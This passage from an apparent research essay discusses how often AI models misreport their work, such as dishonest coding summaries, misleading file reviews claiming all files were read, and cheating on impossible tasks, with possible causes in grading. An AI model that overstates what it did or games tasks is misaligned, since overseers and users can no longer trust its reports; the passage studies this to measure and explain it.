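Developers report large improvements. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release), reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But in a different test, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 100 file reviews. Both figures can be right, so a low rate on one kind of work is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

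*Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports a similar drop in cheating on tasks that use a computer's graphical interface. When the instructions warned against cheating, Mythos Preview's rate was 3.8%, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

Greenblatt was sceptical of that system card because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also been favourable. He pointed out that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. A fixed set of tests can also exaggerate progress, because models tend to oversell their work on tasks near the limit of their ability, and a task near one model's limit may be easy for the next.

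Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's alignment testing now covers longer tasks and impossible ones, "though it still has limits". It also reports the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but its report concerns the model's effect on AI research and doesn't assess its alignment.

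In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He estimated a chance of about 45% that they would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree.

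### Whether grading caused it

The most direct evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Unlike outside users, OpenAI can inspect the model's training, but this is the company's own account.

As a remedy, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In the inequality for disguised failures, this raises h, the reward for an honest unfinished answer. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but 94% of their incomplete file reviews were still misleading. They may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they skipped part of a long one. Nobody can tell how much the training helped without a comparison model that didn't get it.

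False claims could also arise without any mistake by a grader. Suppose every training task has ten files, and the model always reads all ten and truthfully reports that it has, so it deserves its reward. In training, reading all the files and reporting it always happened together. Given 240 files, the model might read 150 and still report that it read them all.

The experiments on beliefs about grading show that an expected grader can change what a model claims, but they don't show which kind of training produced the habit. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same short tasks, one with a grader that checks the log and the other with a grader that reads only the final message. If both copies then made false claims equally often on long tasks, the grader's mistakes would not be the main cause.
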